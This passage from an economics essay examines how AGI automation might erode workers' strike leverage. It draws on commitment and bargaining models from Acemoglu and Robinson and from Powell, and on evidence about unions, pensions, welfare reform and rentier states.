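These are illustrations of how the mechanism works, and Korinek and Suh don't say which is most likely.

They do not discuss strikes, but their equations imply that a total strike could still stop the economy after wages collapse and before automation is complete. Some tasks would still need people during that period, and output would fall to zero if nobody did them. On the five-year path, workers would have about two years in which they were badly paid but collectively indispensable. Using that power would be difficult, and workers would need to be organised already, because an employer could replace any individual striker with someone equally badly paid.

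Wages fare worse if production also needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. When Korinek and Suh assume that such a resource earns 10 percent of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after about 25, even on the slow path. They also find that slowing automation could benefit workers substantially, though with growing losses of output.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. His examples of bottlenecks include energy, food, logistics, national security and policing. Supplementary work might include the arts, hospitality and customer support. If AGI can do all work and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. People may keep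 some supplementary work, but only because automating it isn't worth the computing power.

No one's wage can then exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Since computing power can keep growing and human labour can't, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo puts today's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain, and cites an estimate that it could reach 10⁵⁴.

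In Restrepo's end state, people and computers no longer need each other to produce anything, so total output is what the computers make plus what the people make. A total strike would therefore reduce output by exactly the labour share, and workers would lose the extra leverage shown in the table above. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." Soldiers and police would lose their leverage too, because Restrepo includes policing and national security among the bottlenecks.

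Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would be higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. Much of the difference comes from their starting points. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no computers. Korinek and Suh start with workers whose pay is already high because they have plenty of machines to work with, and that pay collapses to what they would earn with no machines. Restrepo's result also assumes that people could always set up a separate economy and produce what they used to, but the AI economy might outbid them for the land and energy they would need.

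If computing power limits automation, pay changes gradually as people move between tasks. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, workers whose jobs AI can't yet do may earn a large premium, then lose it as soon as someone solves the last obstacle to automating their work. Those workers could have enormous leverage for a while, but they would be a shrinking group and might well use it to get a better deal for themselves.

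### Work that people want other people to do

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas argues that human work will stay valuable even when machines can copy it, because people often want a person to be involved. He calls the part of the economy where this applies the relational sector, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and live performance. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

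Imas bases his case on what people buy as they get richer. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now, because as food got cheaper, people spent the money on other things instead of buying ever more food. He cites research attributing over 75 percent of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. If AI makes goods cheap, he expects people to spend more on each other's services. He also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Making a print exclusive raised its value by 44 percent if a human made the art, but by only 21 percent if AI did.

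Imas concedes that labour's overall share may still fall, and claims only that it will remain substantial. Trammell is more pessimistic in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He agrees that even a mild taste for human work could in principle keep the labour share high, because human work would stay scarce as machines multiplied. But he thinks inventors will keep coming up with new things to buy instead. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to under 20 percent today as companies created many alternatives, though the drink itself didn't get worse. People's time is also limited, so an evening at a human concert can't be spent on whatever machines offer. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of American GDP, and the sector's wages less than 0.6 percent.

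Trammell has the better argument about the very long run, but Imas may be right for several decades, which would give people useful time to build institutions. Daniel Susskind, an economist whom Dorrell quotes, adds that people may feel morally obliged to keep humans in medicine and politics, though he accepts that this feeling could change as AI improves.

Workers could lose their leverage even if Imas is right about wages. Nurses can shut a hospital today because patients have no alternative. If competent machine nurses were available, patients would lose human company during a strike but would still be treated. Nurses in that position would still pay taxes, so a government would have some reason to care about their incomes. But they would have less power to shut anything down than the badly paid workers in Korinek and Suh's model.

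### Did policy weaken workers first?

Bivens and Zipperer (2024), of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, blame political decisions for workers' weak bargaining power. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, they argue that American wages have grown slowly since 1979 because governments let employers obstruct unions, left the minimum wage unchanged for long periods and tolerated high unemployment. Their best evidence is the late 1990s, when the internet spread quickly and productivity growth jumped, yet most workers got healthy pay rises because unemployment was low enough that employers had to compete for them.

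Union membership in the United States fell from 20.1 percent of employees (17.7 million people) in 1983 to 10.0 percent (14.7 million) in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The think tank CEPR puts the 2025 rate at 5.9 percent in private companies and 32.9 percent in the public sector. About half of all members work for the government. In office-based industries, where a strike against AI might soon be most relevant, the rate is only 2.1 percent in professional and business services and 1.5 percent in finance, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026).

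The labour share has fallen too. According to Indeed Hiring Lab, workers in American businesses outside farming received 65 percent of output in the early 1950s. By the third quarter of 2025 the share was 53.8 percent, which Fortune (2026) reported as the lowest since records began in 1947. It fell to a new low of 52.9 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Gulf Daily News lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes of the long decline. Nearly all of the fall happened before AI could have had much effect, which supports EPI's position. The latest drop, almost one percentage point in three quarters, is fast by comparison, but quarterly figures are volatile and subject to revision. Statisticians first estimated the share for early 2026 at 54.1 percent and later lowered it to 53.7.

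Bivens and Zipperer make a good case about the past, but we can infer little about AGI from it. The internet left most tasks to people and made them better at those tasks. Low unemployment gives workers bargaining power because employers can't find anyone else to hire, but it stops doing so if employers can buy a machine instead. Bivens and Zipperer acknowledge that AI might be the exception. At a webinar in May 2026, the Economic Policy Institute called its level of alarm "pretty low", but said that ownership would have to be redistributed if AI did cause unprecedented job losses.

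Workers have leverage only if employers need them and they are organised. EPI's history is still important for anyone who wants to act early, because workers in the United States became much less organised while employers still needed them. Better laws could reverse that decline, but only while employers still need people.

### Young workers' jobs in 2026

If AI were already replacing people, the effect would probably show up first among young workers, since employers can stop hiring beginners without firing anyone. In May 2026 the Economic Policy Institute called the direct studies "fairly neutral" and suspected some "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

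The Economic Policy Institute began largely as a critic of conventional views about technology and the economy, so its reading of the studies is not disinterested. But it usefully distinguishes between a rise in overall unemployment, upheaval as some occupations shrink while others grow, and large pay cuts for displaced workers. Graduates could struggle to find programming jobs even if total employment didn't fall. In its report on the class of 2026, the institute describes young graduates' job market as more mixed than headlines suggest.

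The evidence is too mixed to show whether AI has begun to reduce entry-level job openings. No one can say with confidence which jobs are most at risk, either. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) compares models that predict which occupations are vulnerable and finds that their forecasts differ widely.

### Signs of how much time is left

**Output during strikes** is the most direct test of leverage. If a port or a power company ran almost normally through a month-long strike, its workers would have lost most of their leverage. If that became common across energy, freight and food, workers would have very little time left to bargain with their labour.

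In the second quarter of 2026, American output outside farming rose by 1.7 percent and hours worked rose by 0.3 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Businesses produced more per hour but still used slightly more hours of labor. Several years of rising output and falling hours, without a recession or a general choice to work less, would suggest that companies can grow while using less labor.

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1, heavy investment should raise the labour share. If the share keeps falling while capital per worker rises quickly, machines may have begun to replace labour more than they complement it. The latest figures in FRED's *Business Sector* (2026) series, which includes farms, show the share still falling, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent in the third quarter. But weak unions can also lower the share, and workers could keep considerable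 strike power long after it drops.

Once **the cost of AI that can do a whole job** falls below the wage, an employer has a reason to replace the worker, and by Restrepo's reasoning pay can't stay above that cost for long. Tracking the cost could give years of warning for work that also needs robots, but perhaps only months for office work.

If hiring of beginners fell further behind hiring of experienced staff in several countries, and the gap lasted through an economic recovery, that would be an early sign that automation was weakening workers' leverage, while experienced workers still had some to use.

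**Union membership in exposed industries.** A rise would not give workers more time, but they could do more with whatever time they had.

Unemployment, the obvious policy trigger, could rise too late or not at all. In Korinek and Suh's model, everybody keeps a job while wages collapse.

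## Would a promise to share later be kept?

Suppose workers have a few years of leverage left, and a government and the largest AI companies offer them a deal in which unions let automation go ahead and everyone gets a generous income once the machines are running. Both sides could gain, since a long fight would destroy wealth they could have shared. But workers would have to stop resisting automation now, and the income would come due when they could no longer punish anyone for withholding it.

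A government might promise in good faith to pay and then, ten years later, prefer to spend the money on something else. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best for its maker when announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

### Why concessions stop when the threat does

The best-known model of the problem comes from Acemoglu and Robinson's paper explaining Britain's voting reforms as a response to the threat of revolution. It has two players, a rich elite and a poor majority, and the elite begin with all the formal power. The poor would gain from a revolt only in some periods, perhaps because of a slump or a lost war. Each period has a probability *q* of being dangerous in this way, whatever happened in the period before.

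Each period runs in the same order:

1. Everyone learns whether a revolt would pay.
2. The elite decide whether to give the poor the vote. If they don't, they set the tax rate themselves, and the state divides the revenue equally among everyone.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds and leaves the rich with nothing, but it destroys part of the country's capital. If the poor have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax rate.
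4. People put their capital to work and receive their incomes.

The elite will pay to prevent a revolt, but they set the tax at zero when they have nothing to fear. The poor therefore know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. A promise to continue them doesn't change this, because the elite will decide again next period on the same basis.

Extending the vote makes the promise credible because it changes who makes that choice. Once the poor majority sets the tax rate, it will choose a high one every period, including periods when it could not have revolted. The elite lose more this way than through occasional transfers, but they would lose everything in a revolution. This all depends on Acemoglu and Robinson's explicit assumption that nobody can take the vote away again.

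### The model in numbers

Suppose one unit of capital earns 1 per period in the open economy, or 0.6 if its owner uses it at home, where the state can't tax it. A tax above 40 percent would raise nothing, because everyone would use their capital at home. The poor are 80 percent of the population and have one unit each. The rich have 16 each, so the average is 4. A revolt destroys 70 percent of the capital. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning that people value income next period at 90 percent of the same income now.

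With no sharing, a poor person earns 1. In a democracy, that person keeps 0.6 after tax and receives a transfer of 1.6, which is 40 percent of the average income, for a total of 2.2. After a revolt, the poor divide 30 percent of the capital among themselves and get 1.5 each.

If the elite keep power and pay only when threatened, a poor person gets 2.2 in the present dangerous period and in any later one, but 1 in every quiet period. At this discount factor, the present has a weight of 0.1 and the future 0.9, so the average value is 0.1 × 2.2 + 0.9 × (1 + 1.2*q*), or 1.12 + 1.08*q*.

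| What the poor get | Average value per period |
|---|---|
| No sharing | 1.00 |
| Transfers only under threat, *q* = 0.1 | 1.23 |
| Transfers only under threat, *q* = 0.35 | 1.50 |
| Transfers only under threat, *q* = 0.6 | 1.77 |
| Revolt | 1.50 |
| Democracy | 2.20 |

Transfers alone can prevent a revolt only if *q* is above about 0.35. Below that, the poor will revolt unless the elite change the institutions. A majority that can often threaten revolt is therefore less likely to get the vote, which is how Acemoglu and Robinson explain Bismarck's Germany.

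Automation would push *q* towards zero. A union that can strike every year doesn't need much of a guarantee, since it can enforce the deal itself. If the union expects to lose that ability for good, the elite can credibly offer at most one period of transfers, worth 1.12 on this scale, without changing any institution.

The players in this version respond only to the present situation. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson also let them respond to the past, so the poor can punish an elite that stopped paying during a quiet period. The elite may then pay something even in quiet periods, and transfers can prevent a revolt at lower values of *q*. But the poor can't punish the elite until the next dangerous period, so the threat doesn't help people who will never have another one.

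*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) extends the argument to other institutions. It describes an elite that continuously adjusts how much it shares, giving just enough to make revolt unattractive. Constitutional social rights and automatic stabilisers (programmes whose spending rises by itself in a recession) can then fix that amount, as the vote does, and the paper calls the welfare state "a commitment technology". Acemoglu and Robinson noticed that most countries find social security harder to cut than other redistributive programmes, and wondered whether its founders had intended this. Rasmussen and Knutsen's evidence from the years after 1917 also fits, since only the reforms already in force outlasted the fear of revolution.

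### The correction

Acemoglu and Robinson's main result, Proposition 1, is that the elite grant the vote at the first threat whenever *q* is below the threshold, which isn't quite right. If the poor believe they will get the vote at the next threat, they might accept a transfer now and wait. In the example, waiting is better for the poor than revolting whenever *q* is above roughly 0.05, so between 0.05 and 0.35 the elite would do better to make the transfer and keep the vote to themselves. But if the elite did that at every threat, the poor would never get the vote and would be better off revolting.

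In this middle range, neither side can settle on a predictable course. With *q* at 0.2, the outcome in the example is stable only if the elite respond to about 13 percent of threats by granting the vote. They respond to the rest with the largest transfer they can make, after which the poor still revolt about one time in ten.

Acemoglu and Robinson later wrote a correction to the proposition, and a comment on the correction followed in the *Journal of Politics*, *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020). The title points to a way out of the difficulty, which arises because the elite must give the poor either full control or none. Dower, Finkel and colleagues (2017), in *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies*, had already worked out a version in which the elite can choose any degree of representation, meaning the probability that the majority decides policy in a given period.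 The elite's best choice is

$$\text{representation} = 1 - \frac{\kappa}{\delta(1-q)}$$

or zero if that number is negative. Here κ is the proportion of the available wealth that a revolt would destroy and δ is the discount factor. If a revolt would destroy half and δ is 0.9, the majority gets control 38 percent of the time when *q* is 0.1, 21 percent when it is 0.3, and never once *q* passes 0.44. Because the elite concede only just enough to prevent a revolt, the poor gain nothing by waiting for the next concession, and the problem with Proposition 1 goes away.

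The correction makes only a limited difference for automation, because the original result still holds when threats are very rare, and automation would make workers' threats rarer. But the correction does give workers a reason to be wary of offers of a better deal next time. Such an offer can be worth accepting, but only for people who will still be able to make a threat then.

### How well the history fits

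Dower and colleagues tested the model on the Russian reforms of 1864, when Tsar Alexander II set up local assemblies, called zemstva, that could raise taxes and spend them on schools and health care. The law fixed how many seats peasants received in each of 365 districts, and the number varied widely. To isolate the effect of unrest, the researchers used differences in unrest that resulted from religious division and from how widespread serfdom had been. Peasants received fewer seats where they had rebelled more often over the previous dozen years. Most other theories predict the opposite, so the finding is good evidence for Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

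But the same study counts against their explanation for it. If representation makes promises credible, peasants without it should have had to rely on unrest, and frequent unrest should have brought them more redistribution than it did in districts with assemblies. Dower and colleagues measured redistribution by the growth of rural schooling and found the reverse. The comparison is imperfect because the districts without assemblies were mostly in borderlands that the state governed differently, and peasants usually held a minority of the seats where assemblies existed. Still, it tests the commitment mechanism directly.

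*Democracy by Mistake* (2020), a broader survey of every democratization since 1800, concludes that theories in which rulers deliberately share power, whether to prevent revolution or for another reason, may help explain up to about a third of cases. In the rest, rulers were trying to prevent democracy but made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. Even the British evidence is disputed. Osborne (2024) argues in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that Acemoglu and Robinson misinterpreted the Earl Grey statements they quote to support their theory.

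The model explains why promises fail better than it explains how countries became democratic. The survey's finding is not encouraging for workers either, because rulers who need fewer people to keep the economy and the police running can presumably survive more mistakes.

### When power shifts too fast for a bargain

Revolution and the vote are a special case of a more general problem. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell, 2004) finds that bargaining breaks down for the same reason in models of coups, civil wars, preventive wars and party politics. In each, two sides are dividing a flow of benefits over time and can't bind themselves to future divisions, but either can take a costly action that locks in a share. If one side is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise the other enough to stop it from locking in a share first.

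Suppose labour and owners are dividing an income of 1 per period. At a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 10. Labour could secure 0.45 per period, worth 4.5 in total, by taking costly action now, such as a general strike that forces a permanent settlement. To prevent this, owners could hand over at most the entire income of the present period, which is 1. After that, labour can count on only the share that owners couldn't take from it by force, and all those future payments together are worth nine times that share.

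If labour's later share is 0.1, the best peaceful offer is worth 1 + 0.9, or 1.9. Labour should then fight now, even though both sides know that fighting will waste resources. A deal becomes possible when the later share reaches about 0.39. At a share of 0.43, for example, the best offer is worth 4.87.

Powell's condition for failure can be written as

$$M_L + \delta M'_O > B$$

where *M*<sub>L</sub> is what labour can lock in now, *M*′<sub>O</sub> is what owners will be able to lock in next period, and *B* is everything there is to divide. With a later labour share of 0.1, owners can secure 0.9 per period, worth 9. The two claims then come to 4.5 + 8.1, or 12.6, and there is only 10 to go round. With a later share of 0.43 they come to 9.63, which fits.

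The condition can also be read as a limit on how fast power shifts, because bargaining fails when one side's power grows by more than the surplus in a single period. The surplus is whatever the two sides save by not fighting. If a fight would waste a tenth of income and leave each side with 0.45, the surplus is worth 1. In the example, owners gain 3.6 if labour's share drops to 0.1, but only about 0.6 if it drops to 0.43.

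A slow decline would therefore not cause a breakdown, but it could still leave workers with very little. If the share that labour could defend fell by two percentage points a year, it would go from 0.45 to 0.1 in under twenty years, and fighting would not be worthwhile in any year. Owners would have to compensate labour for the decline as it happened, starting with about 63 percent of the first year's income. Workers could in principle save the extra and live on it later, but most of the people who needed the money twenty years on would not be those who had received it. For the money to reach them, someone would have to put it into a fund that they owned.

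The speed of automation also determines how much time there is to negotiate. Korinek and Suh's five-year path to full automation is much closer to the sudden shift in power Powell describes than their slower paths are, though wages and strike power may not fall together.

Groups that expect to lose power can protect their gains with inefficient rules as well as with strikes or revolts. In a model by Rui de Figueiredo that Powell discusses, political parties can protect their policies from later governments by surrounding them with procedures that are hard to undo. This makes the policies rigid, so a party that expects to stay in office would rather avoid it, but a party in power that expects to spend most of the future in opposition does it anyway. De Figueiredo found that fiscal conservatives in weak political positions were significantly more likely to propose giving state governors a veto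 over individual items of spending. This looks much like the case for fixing a share of AI's gains early, which involves accepting a clumsier rule because successors will struggle to remove it.

Powell says the direct evidence for his mechanism is strongest in legislatures, where losing a majority changes a party's power overnight. He is more doubtful about other settings. In his earlier work on war, he thought that shifts in military power caused by economic growth were probably too small to start wars in this way. The same doubt applies to automation, because it might weaken labour only over decades. He also points out that his condition cannot hold if the two sides face the same situation for ever. If each can always punish the other next year, and both care enough about the future, they can cooperate without a formal guarantee. Many ordinary agreements between unions and employers probably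 last for this reason, so their record is weak evidence of what would happen after one side lost its ability to punish.

### Taxing capital once it is built

Governments also face the opposite time inconsistency, in which they promise not to tax wealth heavily and later do so. Economists have paid more attention to this version for most of the history of economics. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the general problem of time inconsistency famous in 1977. Its classic example is the capital levy, a heavy tax on existing wealth.

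Suppose a company will spend $1 billion on a data centre if it expects to have at least $1.1 billion after tax a year later. The data centre will bring in $1.3 billion before tax. A government would benefit from announcing a tax of $200 million, because the company would still build. But once the data centre is built, the government could take nearly all of the $1.3 billion and the data centre would still be there. If the company foresees this, it won't build, and the government will collect no tax.

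Reputation can solve this for a while. If companies build a new data centre every year as long as the government doesn't seize any, then receiving $200 million a year for ever is worth $2 billion at a discount factor of 0.9, which is better than seizing $1.3 billion once. Below a discount factor of about 0.85, the seizure is worth more. A government might well be that impatient if it expects to lose the next election or thinks the country already has most of the machines it will need.

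Whether workers or investors need the guarantee depends on who will have more power once the machines exist. If voters still control the government and the government can still collect taxes, workers lose little by waiting, because they can tax the machines later. In that case, investors need the guarantee. If owners have captured the government or can move their profits out of its reach, the promise to workers is worthless. Data centres are hard to move, unlike software and profits, so workers in a country that has data centres may be able to wait longer than workers in a country that only rents the output of data centres elsewhere.

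Senator Sanders's proposed public fund shows how the two problems interact. If the fund took AI companies' stock without paying for it, that would be a capital levy. It wouldn't undo past investment, but investors would wonder whether the next generation of companies would be treated the same way. A public share that companies know about before they build is easier to defend, because they can account for it when deciding whether to go ahead. Guaranteeing low taxes permanently to reassure investors would be the opposite mistake. It would encourage them to build, but it would also bind voters who might later need the money.

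Investment can also give ordinary people leverage. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) models an elite that holds all the power and can never bind itself to a promise. Other people don't invest because the elite would take whatever they produced, so the economy stays small. The elite solves this by giving property rights to more people, which changes its own incentives until it wants to keep the bargain. But it extends these rights only as far as needed to get people to invest. If machines and their owners could supply all the useful investment, such an elite would have no reason to extend property rights at all.

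### Votes that can be taken away

Acemoglu and Robinson soon dropped the assumption that the vote is permanent. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000, final version 2001), the rich can stage a coup against a democracy. Argentina introduced effective universal male suffrage in 1912 and lost democracy to a coup in 1930. It was democratic again from 1946 to 1955, from 1973 to 1976, and from 1983.

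The capital levy can also cause coups. Voters would like to promise the rich low taxes in return for leaving democracy alone. But coups are attractive mainly in recessions, when there is less output to lose, and once the recession ends voters have every reason to raise taxes again. The rich know this and may take power while they can. Taxes are highest where inequality is greatest, so very unequal countries are the most likely to swing between democracy and rule by the rich.

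In the earlier worked example, a rich person earns 16 without taxes and 11.2 in a democracy, so a coup saves 4.8 per period until the next popular threat brings democracy back. Suppose that a coup costs half a period's income, or 8. If the probability that a threat recurs, *q*, is 0.1, the taxes saved are worth about 25. At 0.35 they are worth about 11.6, so the coup pays in both cases. It stops paying only when *q* is above roughly 0.56. The vote in this example is therefore least secure when threats are rare, which is also when the poor need it most.

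If threats never recur, the savings are worth 48, so a coup would have to cost a rich person three periods of income to be unattractive.

Political scientists call a democracy self-enforcing if everyone strong enough to overturn it prefers to leave it alone. The losers of an election may accept defeat because they expect to win the next one. A coup may also be unattractive because workers would strike, soldiers might refuse orders or investors would leave. As Dower and colleagues note, several scholars, including Barry Weingast, trace the stability of established democracies to citizens' ability to act together. Automation threatens much of that ability, although divisions among the elite could still protect democracy. For example, a company that fears a rival's control of the army has its own reason to support courts and elections.

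Voters can also make a coup less attractive by choosing a lower tax. In the example, a tax of 10 percent instead of 40 would cost a rich person only 1.2 per period, and a poor person would receive 1.3 instead of 2.2. Avoiding the lower tax for ever would be worth 12 to a rich person, which is less than the cost of a coup that destroys a full period's income. Democracy would then survive without any popular threat, and voters would always have a reason to keep taxes low because the danger of a coup would be constant.

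Transfers could stay small because everyone knows that larger ones would provoke a seizure of power. Elections would continue and nobody would break a promise, but this outcome deserves at least as much attention as an open seizure.

Acemoglu and Robinson suggest one way around this. Land reform or better schooling narrows the gap in what people own and can earn, so voters later want lower taxes and the rich have less reason to overthrow them. This works only if the change is hard to reverse. It is also dangerous while it is under way, because the rich can see it coming. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. People who want to spread ownership of AI companies would face a similar timing problem, because they would need to do it while their opponents would still lose a lot by moving against them.

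### Agreeing on a commitment

Even if a commitment would hold, people have to agree on one. *Collective Commitment* (Roessler, Shelegia and Strulovici, 2016) compares a group that makes decisions one at a time with the same group when it can bind itself to a complete plan at the start. If the same coalitions have the deciding say in both cases, the power to commit doesn't help, because either no plan can beat what the group would have done anyway, or every plan loses a vote to some other plan.

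Their example of a slippery slope can be adapted to a tax on AI profits. Three equal blocs of voters are considering a modest tax, which has an even chance of making a much larger one feasible later. Compared with no tax, the blocs value the outcomes like this:

| | Modest tax | Large tax |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | 1 | −2 |
| Bloc B | 2 | 3 |
| Bloc C | −2 | 1 |

If the large tax became feasible, B and C would vote for it. A therefore expects to lose on average from starting with the modest tax. C does too, because the modest tax might be all it gets, so A and C vote together against any tax. A could propose a binding promise to stop at the modest tax, which both A and B prefer to no tax. But C can offer B a promise to move to the large tax whenever possible, which they both prefer to A's proposal. A then reminds C that they would each be better off with no tax, and the bargaining starts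 again.

The result does not apply when the people choosing the plan can override those who would otherwise decide later. Roessler and colleagues give the example of a government binding its successors. The argument for acting early is similar, since workers have a say now and expect to have much less of one after automation. A commitment could therefore be valuable to them, but its value comes from overriding the people who will be in charge when it takes effect. Those people will have a motive to undo it, and perhaps the means. Roessler and colleagues assume that any commitment is perfectly credible, so their theorem doesn't show whether this one would be.

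Agreement is easier when people don't know which position they will end up in, because they may all prefer a rule that treats everyone alike. Many people today can't tell whether they will own a valuable stake in the AI economy or lose their job to it, so they might accept a fixed share for everyone as a form of insurance. Once the winners know who they are, they will have much less reason to agree to it.

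## Do people without leverage still receive transfers?

In the bargaining models, people who can't punish anyone don't receive much for long. Yet rich countries pay large sums to pensioners, disabled people and children, who do little paid work and so mostly can't strike. If their incomes are safe, powerful people do sometimes keep promises to those who can't punish them, and the third premise of the case for acting early is wrong.

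### What non-workers receive today

European Union countries spent 27.3 percent of GDP on social benefits in 2024, according to EUbusiness' *EU spending on social benefits 2024*. Old-age benefits made up 41.5 percent of that spending, or about 11 percent of GDP, and sickness and health care made up 29.7 percent. All other benefits, including those for disabled people, children and the unemployed, came to a little under 8 percent of GDP.

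The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes figures for public pensions alone. These are the percentages of GDP in OECD's *Long-term projections of public pension expenditure*:

| Country | 2025 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16.1 | 15.5 |
| France | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Germany | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Japan | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| United Kingdom | 8.2 | 8.5 |
| Sweden | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| United States | 5.3 | 5.9 |
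| South Korea | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Average of 32 countries | 9.0 | 10.0 |

OECD's *Public expenditure on pensions*, which uses a slightly different measure, reports that average spending has risen from 6.7 to 8.1 percent of GDP since 2000 and that pensions now take 18 percent of all government spending. Union membership fell in most of these countries over the same period, so pensions don't seem to depend closely on union strength.

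Individual pensioners are less secure than total spending suggests. There are now 33 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 20 to 64, and the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) projects 52 by 2050. If pension spending rises only from 9 to 10 percent of GDP by then, each person aged 65 or over will receive about 30 percent less, relative to output per person of working age. Governments have already passed the laws that would bring this about, by raising pension ages and letting benefits grow more slowly than wages.

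Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, take existing transfers to people without leverage as evidence that fears about a basic income may be too fatalistic. A rich person who evades taxes today faces courts and inspectors funded by other taxpayers, who keep paying because they would face the same treatment if they stopped. This could continue even when the money goes to people who produce nothing. But Trammell and Ho point out that charity could be stable for the same reason, if robot owners refused to cooperate with any owner who didn't give. They know of nobody who proposes relying on that arrangement, which a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end.

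### Why pensions are hard to cut

In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), the political scientist Paul Pierson studied Margaret Thatcher's and Ronald Reagan's attempts to make large cuts to the welfare state. Both leaders won re-election and unions in their countries grew much weaker, but most of the large programmes survived. Pierson argued that they survived because a cut hurts a particular group, who notice it at once, while each taxpayer gains too little to care.

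Politicians who do cut pensions therefore tend to do it slowly or to people who aren't yet paying attention. Thatcher's government tied the basic state pension to prices instead of earnings in 1980. No pensioner's payment shrank, but over the next three decades the pension fell from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. In 1983 the US Congress raised the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67. The change affected only people who were about 45 or younger at the time.

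Pierson thought that unions and left-wing parties mattered less for defending welfare states than they had for building them, because a programme creates its own supporters, an effect political scientists call policy feedback. Andrea Campbell gave the best-known example in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). In the early 1950s, older Americans were no more politically active than younger ones. As Social Security grew, it gave older people more income, more free time and something to protect, and they became the most active age group in the country. Organisations such as AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, recruited millions of them. Richer people usually take more part in politics, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were more active than richer ones on the issue of Social Security, because they had more to lose.

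People also feel they have earned their pensions, since they paid contributions for decades. Contributions don't always cover the full cost. In Italy, at least a quarter of public pension spending is funded by something else, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. But a politician who wants to cut pensions still has to persuade people who feel they earned them. And almost every voter expects to grow old or has parents who already have, so a 40-year-old has selfish reasons to defend a benefit that goes to somebody else.

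If Pierson and Campbell are right, transfers can continue after the leverage that won them is gone. Rasmussen and Knutsen found that the reforms of 1919 lasted after the fear of revolution faded, which supports this view.

### The American welfare reform of 1996

The Social Security Act of 1935 created both the American old-age pension and a programme of cash aid for poor children, later called Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC). Any family that met the rules had a legal right to AFDC, and the federal government shared the cost no matter how many families qualified. In 1996, Congress abolished AFDC but left the pension in place.

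Its replacement, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), gives the states a fixed sum of about $16.5 billion a year, which Congress has never raised to keep up with inflation. No family has a federal right to the money. Most adults can receive federally funded aid for no more than five years in their lifetime, and states must require recipients to work or look for work. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, 68 of every 100 poor families with children received cash aid in 1996, and 21 did in 2020.

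Supporters of the reform point out that many single mothers found jobs in the late 1990s and that child poverty fell. Low unemployment and a bigger tax credit for low-paid parents also helped. The people who lost the entitlement had almost no power to keep it, whatever the reform's effect on poverty.

AFDC recipients were a much smaller group than pensioners, about five million families at the peak, and most were children, who can't vote. Their mothers voted at low rates and had nothing like AARP. Policy feedback also worked against them. The political scientist Joe Soss interviewed people on AFDC and people on disability insurance, and found that AFDC recipients had learned from dealing with their caseworkers that speaking up was pointless, while disability recipients had not. Few middle-class voters expected ever to need the programme. Many also believed that recipients were mostly Black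 and unwilling to work, and Martin Gilens found that this belief explained much of white Americans' hostility to welfare.

The same 1996 law barred most legal immigrants who weren't citizens from food stamps and from cash aid for the elderly and disabled. Congress restored some of this aid a year later, so people without votes are not always helpless, but they were an easy target. The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* similarly argues that elections push politicians to share wealth at home, but that there is little precedent for large, sustained transfers from rich countries to people in poor ones. If AI destroys the export jobs that poor countries have used to grow, their citizens will have no work to sell and no vote in the countries that own the machines.

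People who lost their jobs to AI would be closer in number to pensioners than to AFDC families, and many people still in work would expect to join them. They would include lawyers and programmers who vote, know journalists and can run a campaign. This is the best reason to expect that they would be treated more generously than poor families on AFDC were in 1996.

But a pension is safest when people have worked for it. An American generally needs ten years of paid work to qualify for a Social Security pension, so a generation that never found jobs would never earn one. Voters might also keep demanding that people work even when there is little work to do. *Work in a World of Abundance*, from the conservative think tank AEI, suggests that society may need to revive the value of work as a source of purpose and structure if AI makes everyone rich. *AI could destroy the labor market* (Bruenig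 2026) reports polling by Blue Rose Research in which 54 percent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, while only 17 percent preferred direct income support.

### Does oil money weaken democracy?

All of these programmes are in countries whose governments need most adults to work. States funded mainly by oil are closer to the economy people fear AGI could create, because a few thousand workers and some foreign engineers can produce most of the government's income.

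A rentier state gets most of its income from outside its domestic economy and needs little tax from its people. Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse* traces the idea to a 1970 essay on Iran by Hossein Mahdavy, who observed that a government with enough foreign oil money could bribe or repress its critics without taxing anyone. Later writers put this as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American revolutionary slogan.

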